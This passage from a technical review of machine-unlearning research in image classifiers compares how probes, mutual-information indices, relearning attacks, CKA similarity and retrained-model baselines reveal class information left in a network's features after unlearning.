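so the car gets 8 for "truck" and 1 for "ship", and the model calls it a truck. But a probe with labelled cars to learn from can compute wheels − 2 × cargo bed, which is 4 for the car and −2 for both the truck and the ship. The network learned both features from other classes, and the probe only had to combine them differently.

Recognising forgotten images with a linear probe requires features learned in training. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, a similar probe on CIFAR-100 recognised 75.5% of forgotten images from the features of a retrained ResNet-18, compared with 4.6% from those of an untrained one.

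A probe's accuracy on an unlearned model therefore has two possible sources: generally useful features, and whatever the earlier training on the forgotten class left behind. A retrained model has only the first. The evidence of residue is thus the difference

excess = probe accuracy on the unlearned model − probe accuracy on the retrained model.

On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy exceeds the retrained model's by about 15 points for random labels and SalUn and by 8 for UNSIR. SCRUB's probe accuracy of 74.8% is high, but it is 2.6 points below the retrained model's, so it is not evidence of residue. Gao and colleagues correctly list SCRUB and NegGrad+ among the methods that leave highly discriminative features, but retraining also leaves such features.

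The CIFAR-100 results show that the rule needs a second condition. The probe recognised 85.2% of forgotten images from the retrained models but only 75.0% from the original ones, so the original models have an excess of −10 points even though they have forgotten nothing. A negative excess can count in favour of an unlearning method only if the original model's excess is clearly positive. Otherwise the test cannot detect the class even in a model that was trained on it.

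Several things could have caused the reversal. The averages cover only five classes, with standard deviations of 6 points for the retrained models and 12 for the original ones. The score also ignores false alarms. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 76.0% with the retrained model's own output layer to 74.1% with the probe, a loss of about 190 test images, while the forgotten class has only 100. If many of those 190 images received the forgotten label, the probe was overusing it. AUROC does penalise false alarms, and on it Muizz and colleagues' retrained models scored below their original ones on CIFAR-100. Overfitting may also play a part. The original model's features are tidier on images it trained on than on new ones, so a probe that learns from the training images may put the boundary in the wrong place, whereas all images of the forgotten class are new to a retrained model.

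When Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes at once, the probe's accuracy followed the expected order. It recognised 75.9% of forgotten images using the original models' features, 72% to 73% after unlearning with random labels or SalUn, and 60.9% using the retrained models' features. Each set of ten contained two complete groups of related classes, so the retrained model had no closely related classes to learn from.

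Pretraining can also make the gap between the original and retrained models too small for a probe to measure how much an unlearned model retains. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the probe recognised 97.7% of the examples in a forgotten CIFAR-10 class from the retrained model and 98.2% from the original.

### An output layer that no longer points at the features

How can a model have a neat cluster of car features and never predict "automobile"? Gao and colleagues' answer starts from *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears in classifiers after long training:

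1. The features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. For three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.
3. Each class's output weights point in the same direction as its mean.
4. The output layer therefore gives each image the label of the nearest class mean.

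They then assume that the features stay fixed and work out which output weights are best if training raises the loss on one class and lowers it on the others. The forgotten class's weights turn to point directly away from its mean. The weights of every retained class tilt somewhat towards that mean:

w_forgotten = −(1 − γ) μ_forgotten
w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_forgotten

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Take automobile, truck and ship, with means of length 1. The dot product of any two different means is then −0.5. With α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the scores change as follows.

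| Image and weights | Automobile | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, before unlearning | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car, after unlearning | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Truck, before unlearning | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Truck, after unlearning | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.7 |

The model still recognises trucks, but it now ranks "automobile" last as a label for a car. Every car's features are unchanged, however, so the nearest-class-centre test would still identify all of them. The tie between "truck" and "ship" also shows that, in a fully collapsed network, the argument doesn't determine which labels forgotten images get, so it gives no reason to expect agreement with a retrained model.

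Gao and colleagues checked the prediction by measuring the distance between each class's output weights and its centred mean, after scaling both to length 1. On CIFAR-10, unlearning increased this distance for the forgotten class and left it almost unchanged for the retained ones. They also ran the unlearning methods on the output layer alone. With random labels, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 93.4% on the retained CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 92.9% when the whole network could change.

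The proof shows that a model can reach zero forget accuracy with fixed features. Because it assumes the features are fixed, it can't show that a given method leaves them unchanged. The probe results suggest that random labels and SalUn come close to doing so on CIFAR-10. But SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD lowered probe accuracy by 19 to 32 points, so they must have changed the features.

The proposed remedy uses a *class-mean-features classifier* to keep the output layer from turning away. Its output weights are each class's centred mean feature vector, scaled to length 1. Gao and colleagues recomputed these weights once per pass over the data and held them fixed in between, so an unlearning method could lower forget accuracy only by changing the features.

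This made forgetting much harder. CIFAR-10 models unlearned with random labels still recognised 80.7% of the forgotten class's images in their own output. UNSIR did best, with a forget accuracy of 12.9%, a probe accuracy of 31.2% and 91.8% accuracy on the retained classes. Gao and colleagues write that the class-mean versions consistently leave less information about the forgotten class in the features than retraining does. Their results support this for UNSIR in every setting, and for all five methods when a single CIFAR-100 class is removed. But on CIFAR-10, the probe recognised about 85% of forgotten images after the class-mean versions of random labels and SalUn, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model.

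### The Information Difference Index

The two conditions on the probe can be combined by dividing an unlearned model's excess by the original model's. On CIFAR-10 this gives 0.91 for SalUn and −0.15 for SCRUB, where 1 means as readable as before unlearning and 0 means as readable as after retraining. The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues has the same form, but it replaces probe accuracy with mutual information and adds up several layers:

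IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)]

Z_ℓ denotes the features at layer ℓ, and u, r and o mark the unlearned, retrained and original models. Y is 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 if not. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is how much the features reduce uncertainty about Y. If one image in ten belongs to the forget set, that uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so I(Z; Y) cannot exceed 0.47 bits at any layer. Suppose that I(Z; Y) at a single layer is 0.45 bits in the original model, 0.35 in the retrained one and 0.43 in the unlearned one. The IDI is then (0.43 − 0.35)/(0.45 − 0.35) = 0.8.

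Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a deep network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. They freeze the network up to layer ℓ, reset the later layers to random weights, and train those layers to match each image's features with the right value of Y. The estimate is higher when the trained layers match them better. They compute it only for the last few blocks, since earlier ones hardly differ between the original and retrained models.

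The table gives results for unlearning one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and five ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. Head distillation is the paper's method, which edits the output layer in 6.2 seconds, and Bad Teacher is the method of Chundawat and colleagues.

| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Head distillation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 |
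| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the index agrees well with Gao and colleagues' probe. SalUn and random labels leave most of the removable information in place, while SCRUB ends near the retrained model. The ranking is different on ImageNet, where SCRUB retains about half of it and plain fine-tuning a tenth.

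Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA, first trains the network to pull each retained class into a tighter cluster, which forces forgotten images into those clusters. It then fine-tunes the whole network on the retained data. COLA's IDI is close to zero on both datasets, and its overall CIFAR-10 test accuracy is within 0.3 points of the retrained model's.

A model can have an IDI of 0 and still differ from a retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues treat that score as a sign that the two cannot be told apart. The formula adds signed differences, so extra information in one layer can cancel a shortage in another. Two models can also hold the same amount of information about the forgotten class but organise it quite differently.

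Negative IDI scores, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning, also need careful interpretation. An untrained network scores −1.28 on CIFAR-10, so a method can lower its IDI just by damaging the features. One method that scored −0.35 also lost two points of test accuracy.

### The gap widens with fewer labels

The advantage of random-label methods over retraining depends heavily on how many labelled images of the forgotten class the tester uses. Jeon and colleagues trained new output layers on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, including about 100 images of the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used only five images and averaged their features to get a class centre.

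| Labelled images of the forgotten class | Test | After SalUn | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Gao and colleagues' probe | 92.6% | 77.4% |
| About 100 | Jeon and colleagues' new output layer | over 82% | at most 41% |
| 5 | Habbati and colleagues' class centre | 93.2% | 41.5% |

The three rows come from separately trained networks and different tests, so only the broad pattern is informative. A probe trained on 5,000 images can learn the class almost from scratch, so even the retrained model does well. A tester with only a handful of images has to rely on a cluster that already exists in the network's features, which makes small-sample tests better at detecting what earlier training left behind. They also resemble what an outsider with a few photographs could do.

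SalUn trains on random labels and updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Habbati and colleagues tested whether this choice of weights matters by comparing it with an equally large random selection and with updating all the weights, for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and three seeds. The five-image test recognised between 93% and 94% of forgotten images in all three cases, compared with 25.5% when the centre was computed from an untrained network's features.

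Their explanation is that all three versions change the same part of the network. Before SalUn selects any weights, about 92% of the forget set's squared gradient lies in the last two blocks and the output layer. The retained images' gradient is concentrated there to nearly the same degree, so this seems to be a general property of trained networks. It explains why the three versions behave alike, but not why a linear probe can still separate the forgotten class. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer, forcing the changes into earlier layers, the model still stopped predicting the class and a probe could still separate it.

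The random labels are a likelier cause. If each car gets a random wrong label, the loss is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to the nine other classes for every car. To do that, the network has to recognise that the image shows a car. The training therefore favours a compact cluster of cars, which would also explain why Gao and colleagues' nearest-centre test did better on CIFAR-100 after unlearning with random labels (87.2%) than before (75.0%).

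On CIFAR-100, the five-image test barely distinguished the unlearned, retrained and untrained networks. It recognised 25.5% of forgotten images after SalUn, 25.5% after retraining and 22.4% with an untrained network. Habbati and colleagues rightly do not take this as evidence of successful unlearning, because five images are too few to locate one class among a hundred similar ones.

Dehghani and colleagues went further and used no images. Their attack retrains the output layer on random feature vectors, using those the model labelled least confidently as examples of the forgotten class. Because the attack has no labelled images, it cannot learn the class from labels, as a labelled probe might.

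Even so, it raised accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from zero to an average of 32.7% in retrained models. The average was 96.2% for Bad Teacher, 80.9% for SalUn and 33.2% for SCRUB. Dehghani and colleagues combine the share of retained accuracy that survives, R_r, with the gain in forget accuracy, R_f, into a *Relearning Score*:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

They then subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. The average accuracies imply scores of about 0.95 for Bad Teacher and 0.49 for both SCRUB and the retrained models. In their main results, they report an excess of 0.12 for SCRUB, but this is the largest value over ten classes, and one class out of ten can easily exceed its baseline by chance.

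A failed attack is only weak evidence that a model has forgotten a class. After a method called DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, this attack recovered none of them, but another that used five real images reached 39%.

### Erasing more than retraining does

*Forgotten but Recognizable* rejects the retrained model as a baseline. It gives the example of a company that sells feature vectors of faces. When someone asks the company to delete their data, it retrains its model without their photographs. A customer who has a few pictures of that person can still train a classifier on the new features and recognise them. It makes no difference to that person whether the network used their photographs or other people's to learn to tell faces apart. On this view, high probe accuracy on a retrained model is a failure, and the failure is worse for more accurate models.

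Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, the probe recognised an average of 80.1% of forgotten images from the original models' features and 78.4% from the retrained models' features. These averages understate the effect of retraining, because 12 of the combinations used a fixed pretrained network as the feature extractor. Retraining those models replaced only the output layer and could not change the features. In the other nine combinations, the difference must average about four percentage points, which is still small.

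The proposed method, ERASE, leaves the network unchanged and edits its features before release. When the model assigns an input to a forgotten class, ERASE moves the feature vector to a randomly chosen remaining class. The moved vectors must match that class in average and spread, since a new classifier could otherwise learn to detect them. ERASE estimates both from the model, while a second version, ERASE-M, uses statistics that the company stored for every class before the unlearning request. With ERASE-M, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of forgotten images on average, and a small neural network recognised 0.09%.

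LEACE, an older method that equalises the averages of all classes, reduced the linear probe's accuracy to 22.8%, but the second classifier, a small neural network, still recognised 71.0%. Low accuracy from a linear probe may therefore mean only that the class is no longer *linearly* separable.

Gao and colleagues are also open to this goal, and suggest that unlearning methods might outperform retraining by making features less transferable. But customers pay for transferable features. ERASE reportedly keeps most of the original accuracy on new tasks, such as recognising people who were not in the training data.

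ERASE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the deleted photographs still influence them, and anyone who obtains the weights has the original model. ERASE also cannot prevent a customer with labelled pictures of the person from running them through another face-recognition network.

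## ImageNet models whose outputs match retraining and whose features do not

Most of the experiments so far removed one class from a small network. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then used nine unlearning methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes. Retraining without those classes took about 78 hours. They compared each unlearned model with the retrained one on accuracy and features.

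### Accuracy after forgetting 100 classes

Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random labels, SalUn and SCRUB have all appeared in earlier experiments. The other four methods are:

- **Pseudo-labelling** gives each forgotten image the retained label that the original model ranks highest, and trains on that label.
- **DUCK** and **SCAR** move the features of each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class.
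- **Contrastive unlearning** uses a loss that separates forgotten images from retained ones in feature space.

Gradient ascent, random labels, SalUn and pseudo-labelling trained only on the forgotten images and finished in 25 to 34 minutes. The other methods also trained on retained images and took 5.5 to 20 hours.

Kim and colleagues summarise accuracy in a score called AGL. For any set of images S, let G(S) be the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on S. Then

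AGL = [1 − G(forget set)] × [1 − G(retain set)] × [1 − G(forgotten test images)] × [1 − G(retained test images)]

AGL stands for "average gap of logit-based metrics", although the score is a product and higher values are better. One large gap is enough to make the score low. Gradient ascent reduced forget accuracy to 1.5%, but it also left retained accuracy more than 64 percentage points below the retrained model's, so its AGL is 0.985 × 0.354 × 0.985 × 0.357 ≈ 0.12.

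| Model | Test accuracy, forgotten classes | Test accuracy, retained classes | AGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0% | 75.6% | 1 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.96 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.94 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.92 |
| SCAR | 3.9% | 77.4% | 0.87 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5% | 76.0% | 0.78 |
| SalUn | 9.3% | 19.1% | 0.15 |
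| Random labels | 5.5% | 13.0% | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.12 |

AGL compares accuracies, so it does not measure agreement on individual photographs.

### Features on other datasets

Companies often reuse an ImageNet network as a feature extractor for later tasks, so Kim and colleagues measured the features on three other image datasets. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday objects, CUB has 200 bird species, and DomainNet-126 has 126 classes in photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches.

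They used CKA to compare each model's features with the retrained model's. They also measured how useful the features were, with a *nearest-neighbour test* that needs no training. It stores the features of 80% of a dataset with their labels, finds the five stored images most similar to each remaining image, and assigns the majority label. The combined score is

AGR = (1 − gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy) × CKA to the retrained model

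with both quantities averaged over the three datasets. For DUCK, this gives (1 − 0.018) × 0.863 ≈ 0.85.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour gap to retraining | CKA to the retrained model | AGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 points | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DUCK | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 3.8 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 2.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
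| SCRUB | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SalUn | 35.7 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Random labels | 36.3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Kim and colleagues leave the original model's combined scores blank, but the values in these tables follow from the other numbers they report. The original model's AGR of 0.81 is a problem for the score, because this model has forgotten nothing, yet it ties with fine-tuning and beats six other methods. DUCK, the best method, scores only 0.04 higher.

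AGR alone is therefore close to useless as a test of forgetting. On two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, fine-tuning had the highest AGR of any unlearning method, yet the fine-tuned models still recognised 66% and 56% of test images from the forgotten classes.

Kim and colleagues combine the two scores by taking their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR), which is low if either score is low. The original model, which still predicts the forgotten classes, gets only 0.09. However, the combined score would not detect the logit mask from Muizz and colleagues' experiments. Masking the 100 forgotten outputs would give an AGL of about 0.94 and leave AGR at the original model's 0.81. The harmonic mean would then be about 0.87, behind only DUCK (0.90) and pseudo-labelling (0.89).

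### Features that hardly move

Pseudo-labelling nearly matches the retrained model's accuracy, but its features are as good as the original model's for other recognition tasks. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy is within 0.1 points of the original's on all three datasets. On birds, it scores 43.3%, compared with 43.4% for the original and 36.9% for the retrained model.

Kim and colleagues suspected that such methods mostly change the output layer. To check, they ran the methods again with every other layer frozen. For many methods, AGL hardly changed, and the features of the fully trained version were very similar to those of the frozen version. Because the frozen version keeps the original model's features, this similarity is another measure of how little the features changed.

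In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han fine-tuned only the output layer of a ResNet-18 on a small sample of retained images. This was enough to reduce forget accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that rotating a few rows of output weights is a much simpler change than reorganising the features and satisfies the loss equally well, so training makes that change instead. This seems right for pseudo-labelling in particular, since the original model already ranks the assigned label near the top.

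All nine unlearned models had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is a harsh test, because each unlearned model started from the original's weights and the retrained model passes only because it is compared with itself. A second model retrained from another seed might fail.

### Features damaged for every class

Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn failed in the opposite way, producing features with very low similarity to those of both the original and the retrained model. After gradient ascent, nearest-neighbour accuracy on Office-Home fell from the original model's 80% to 30%, although the unlearning was not meant to make the model worse at recognising everyday objects.

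Kim and colleagues blame unbounded loss functions. Gradient ascent raises the loss on forgotten images, and since that loss can grow forever, training has no natural stopping point. But this can't explain the random-label result, because that method minimises an ordinary loss. Pseudo-labelling also trained only on forgotten images and used the same kind of loss, so the main difference between the two methods was the labels. If the class to be forgotten is a breed of dog, pseudo-labelling probably relabels its photographs as a similar breed. Random labelling gives them labels such as "teapot" or "bridge", and to learn those, the network may have to break features it also uses to recognise the remaining breeds.

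The results are also a reason not to judge a method by one experiment. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 work, random labels and SalUn left the forgotten class almost as readable as before. On ImageNet, with no retained images to train on, the same two methods ruined the network.

### Why distance from the original is not enough

Kim and colleagues suggest that when retraining is impractical, an experimenter could instead measure how far the features have moved from those of the original model. Their own results are evidence against this substitute, because the features of the three ruined networks moved very far, so these networks would look like the most thorough examples of forgetting.

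The retrained model shows how far the features ought to move. With 100 random classes removed, the CKA between the original and retrained models on ImageNet is 0.88:

| Model | CKA to the original | CKA to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output layer changed | 1 | 0.88 |
| Features damaged for every class | low | low |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 1 |

A model whose CKA to the original is 0.1 has changed much more than retraining would change it. Even a value of exactly 0.88 would be weak evidence that a model's features match those of a retrained model, since features can move by the right amount in the wrong direction. Random noise, which is unrelated to any particular class, can also sharply lower similarity to the original. When Kim and colleagues added it to the weights' training during pseudo-labelling, nearest-neighbour accuracy and both CKA values collapsed together once the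 noise was strong enough.

A smaller experiment with a linear probe supports the same conclusion. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied *vertical federated learning*, in which several organisations each hold part of every input and send features to the one that holds the labels. Other organisations can therefore inspect the features without going through the output layer.

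Boundary Unlearning, one of the methods tested, relabels forgotten images with a neighbouring class. On CIFAR-10 its forget accuracy was 0%. Its CKA to the original model was 0.956, compared with 0.989 for the retrained model, so by that measure it had changed more than retraining required. The extra change reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 47.4%, compared with 89.7% for the retrained model. It also didn't make the forgotten class harder to detect than in the retrained model. A probe could tell forgotten images from retained ones 86.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the retrained model.

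Training for 20 passes over the data shrank the probe's advantage over retraining to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the retained classes fell to 21.8%. On chest X-rays, the advantage stayed at about 15 points however long training ran. Yu and colleagues also describe their unlearned models as closer to the original than to the retrained model, but their tables give CKA only to the original, which is not enough to support that comparison.

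### Choosing classes that a later task needs

A CKA of 0.88 between the original and retrained models leaves only a narrow range for comparing unlearning methods, because a method that leaves the features unchanged scores 0.88 and a perfect one scores 1. Kim and colleagues attribute the high similarity to the remaining classes. If a random draw removes one kind of finch, the training data still contains many other birds, and the network learns much the same features from them.

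They therefore propose removing the classes that most resemble a later task. They average the features of each ImageNet class and of each class in the later dataset, compare the averages by cosine similarity, and remove the ImageNet classes that match most closely. For Office-Home, they take the best matches for its 65 classes and then the next 35, for a total of 100.

The effect is clearest for birds. The table gives results on CUB, where the original model's nearest-neighbour accuracy is 43.4%.

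| ImageNet classes removed | CKA, original to retrained | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, retrained | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.82 | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| 100 most similar to CUB | 0.70 | 23.9% | 37.3% |
| 200 most similar | 0.63 | 19.1% | 36.0% |
| 300 most similar | 0.60 | 14.0% | 35.8% |

A network that never trained on these classes becomes steadily worse at telling bird species apart, while the pseudo-labelled network keeps most of its ability. The pseudo-labelled network's AGL stays at about 0.95 in all three harder tests, but its AGR on birds falls from 0.65 to 0.52. In one Office-Home example, the five images it retrieved as nearest to a query were also much like those the original model retrieved, and unlike the retrained model's.

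Which classes are removed matters less for some tasks. For DomainNet-126, removing the 100 most similar classes lowered the CKA between the original and retrained models only from 0.82 to 0.80, presumably because the model can learn the same features from many other ImageNet classes.

Testing on random classes is reasonable if the actual request is to forget unrelated classes. Retraining would then change the features only slightly, so a model that keeps the original features is nearly right. But such a test can't distinguish methods that would handle a harder request from those that would not.

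Some of the failures on the harder requests may come from poor settings, because Kim and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for random classes. SCRUB's accuracy on retained classes was 65.7% after forgetting random classes and 0.1% after forgetting the 100 classes most similar to Office-Home. With the same change, contrastive unlearning's CKA to the retrained model on Office-Home fell from 0.86 to 0.10. But when they removed 200 similar classes, using the settings for 200 random classes, its CKA was 0.85. Removing more of the similar classes should have made the task harder, so the low CKA at 100 was probably due to poor settings.

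### Where the forgotten classes go

These CKA values do not show what happens to the forgotten classes in particular. Seo and colleagues propose a measure for this, *dimensional alignment*. It takes the penultimate features of the retained images, finds the main directions in which they lie, and asks how much of the forgotten images' features lies in those directions too:

DA = ‖F Fᵀ U Uᵀ‖ / ‖F Fᵀ‖

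F holds the features of the forgotten images, one column per image, and the columns of U are the main directions of the retained images' features. The double bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. Suppose a network has three features and the retained images use only the first two. A single forgotten car image with features (3, 0, 4) has an alignment of 3/5 = 0.6, because its feature vector has length 5 and the part within the retained images' directions has length 3. If its features were (4, 0, 3), the alignment would be 0.8.

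On CIFAR-10, alignment was 0.34 for the original models and 0.79 for the retrained ones. A network can form directions specific to cars if it trains on them, but otherwise it has to represent cars with features it learned from other classes, such as trucks and ships. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100 (0.50 and 0.74) and Tiny-ImageNet (0.59 and 0.73), which have more classes that can share features.

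Each alignment value is computed from one model, so the order of the units doesn't matter, but you need a retrained model to know what the value should be. The measure also misses damage. The method EU-k retrains the last few layers from scratch on a small sample of retained images. On Tiny-ImageNet, its alignment was 0.77, slightly above the retrained model's 0.73, but a probe's accuracy on the retained classes was only 19%, compared with 58% after retraining.

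Alignment can also show a difference that probe accuracy doesn't. After gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on the forgotten class was 66.8%, close to the retrained model's 65.4%, but alignment was 0.55 instead of 0.79. Seo and colleagues' method, MUDA, trains the network to raise alignment and matched the retrained model's 0.79. Because alignment was the training target, MUDA's probe accuracy is better evidence. It was 66.4% on the forgotten class and 92.3% on the others, both close to the retrained model's.

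*DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the movement of forgotten classes more directly. It applied seven unlearning methods to two convolutional networks and two transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and computed the average distance between images of the forgotten class and images of its nearest retained class. Unlearning reduced this distance in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the classes also moved closer by cosine similarity in 10.

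The methods seem to have squeezed the whole feature space together, and the forgotten class moved with it. Its shift looks like the move towards neighbouring classes that retraining produces, as when cars merge with trucks, but retained classes also moved closer to their nearest neighbours, in 10 combinations by distance and 11 by cosine similarity. Classes from other datasets that the networks had never trained on did the same, in 9 combinations by distance and 11 by cosine similarity.

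In 10 of the 12 combinations, retraining brought the forgotten class even closer to its neighbour by cosine similarity. The unlearned models had therefore usually moved in the right direction but not far enough. This may be partly because the set-up let the methods change only the output layer and the last stage of each network.

The forgotten class also had a different shape in feature space than it did in the retrained model. On all three datasets, both transformers clustered its images more tightly after unlearning than after retraining, as measured by Euclidean distance. ResNet-18 spread them out more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues found that their own method, which protects the retained classes by training the output layer on synthetic features, matched the retrained model's features no better. On CIFAR-100 with Swin-T, one version of the method came within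 0.001 of retraining on a score that combines forgetting with retained accuracy, but the geometry of its features still differed from the retrained model's.

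## How much retrained models differ from one another

The random seed sets a network's starting weights, the order of the images, and how training crops and flips them. Retraining with another seed therefore gives a different but equally valid reference. A gap between an unlearned model and one retrained model counts as a fault only if it exceeds the usual gap between two retrained models.

### Label agreement has no baseline

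Nobody seems to have published how often independently retrained classifiers give the same label to images of a class that none of them trained on. Muizz and colleagues had only one retrained model per class and used one seed throughout, so their experiments cannot provide this rate. Andreou and colleagues retrained with ten seeds but published no agreement rates, and their software compares each unlearned model only with its own retrained model.

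*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports the nearest published figures, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Unlearned and retrained models gave different labels to about 3% to 5% of examples with low memorisation scores and 7% to 15% of examples with high ones. These figures don't measure how much retrained models differ from one another, because each comparison includes an unlearned model. The forget sets were also selections of individual examples rather than a whole class, so much of the agreement could come from both models labelling the examples correctly.

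Measuring the missing baseline on small networks would take little compute. Ten retrained models form 45 pairs, and comparing their predicted labels on the 1,000 test images of the forgotten class requires no further training. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, training ten such ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 took 3,519 seconds in total, just under an hour, on one data-centre graphics card.

### Ten retrained models as a reference

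Yong, Ong and Chan trained those ten models to measure the spread in features. They removed the airplane class from CIFAR-10, retrained each model with a different seed, and set aside another retrained model as a control. They put the control through the same test as the unlearned models. Because the control was itself retrained, it should pass if the test is sound.

For CKA on airplane images, the test works like this:

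1. Compute CKA between the penultimate features of every pair of retrained models.
2. Compute the tested model's CKA with each of the ten and take the average.
3. Draw ten models at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and find the range of pairwise values in that draw. Check whether the tested model's average falls outside it.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. If the model falls outside in at least 95% of draws, the verdict is a mismatch. If it does so in at most 5%, the verdict is that the test found none. Anything in between is inconclusive.

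The draws pick whole models because the 45 pairs overlap, and a single odd model affects nine of them.

The table gives the results. POUR-P projects the penultimate features and leaves all earlier layers unchanged, while POUR-D also trains the network. Boundary Shrink is the relabelling form of Boundary Unlearning. The last column is the share of airplane images that a linear probe recognised.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images | Probe |
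|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range among the ten retrained models | – | – | 0.777–0.836 | 0.914–0.936 | – |
| Retrained control | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
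| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

On forgotten images, all seven unlearned models fell outside the range in every draw, while the control fell outside in only 0.09% of draws. SSD and SCRUB never predicted "airplane", but their features differed from those of retrained models by much more than a change of seed would explain.

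The original model's CKA with the retrained models was 0.580. SSD raised it only to 0.603, while a typical retrained model reaches 0.80. SCRUB lowered it, making the model's features less similar to the retrained models' than they were before unlearning.

The original model's CKA on retained images, 0.916, is within the range for retrained models. A test using only those images could not distinguish a model that had forgotten nothing from a correctly retrained one.

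In the ImageNet experiments of Kim and colleagues, every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the single retrained model, but a second retrained model might have been too. On CIFAR-10, at least, a second retrained model would probably be closer to the first, because two retrained models resemble each other on forgotten images (0.80) much more than either resembles the original (0.58).

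A model can fail to match retrained models without retaining more information about the class. SCRUB is far outside the range, but the probe recognised 46.0% of airplanes from its features, almost the same as from a retrained model's. The probe may not have been very strong, since it trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate, and Gao and colleagues' probe reached 77.4% on retrained CIFAR-10 models. Even so, it easily separated SCRUB from Amnesiac and POUR-P. SCRUB seems to have rearranged the features in a way that retraining would not, without making airplanes easier to recognise.

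Yong and colleagues started their ten CIFAR-10 models from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class. If all ten shared the same pretrained weights, they are probably more alike than ten models with independent random starts, and the range is too narrow. The gap between 0.60 and 0.78 is large enough that conclusions based on it may well still hold with a wider range, but those based on POUR-P's borderline results on retained images might not.

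The results also depend on the similarity measure. With SVCCA, an older measure that compares the main directions of two sets of features, the control scored lower and the unlearned models looked closer to it. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it better matches networks that started from different random weights. They found similar mismatches with CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. However, they used only one retrained model in each of these settings, so the mismatches can't be compared with the range among retrained models.

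### Why passing the test proves little

Yong and colleagues use their test only to show that a model differs from retrained models, which they conclude when it falls outside the range. A model inside the range may still differ in ways the test doesn't measure. They also prove that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs on every training image and still have different features.

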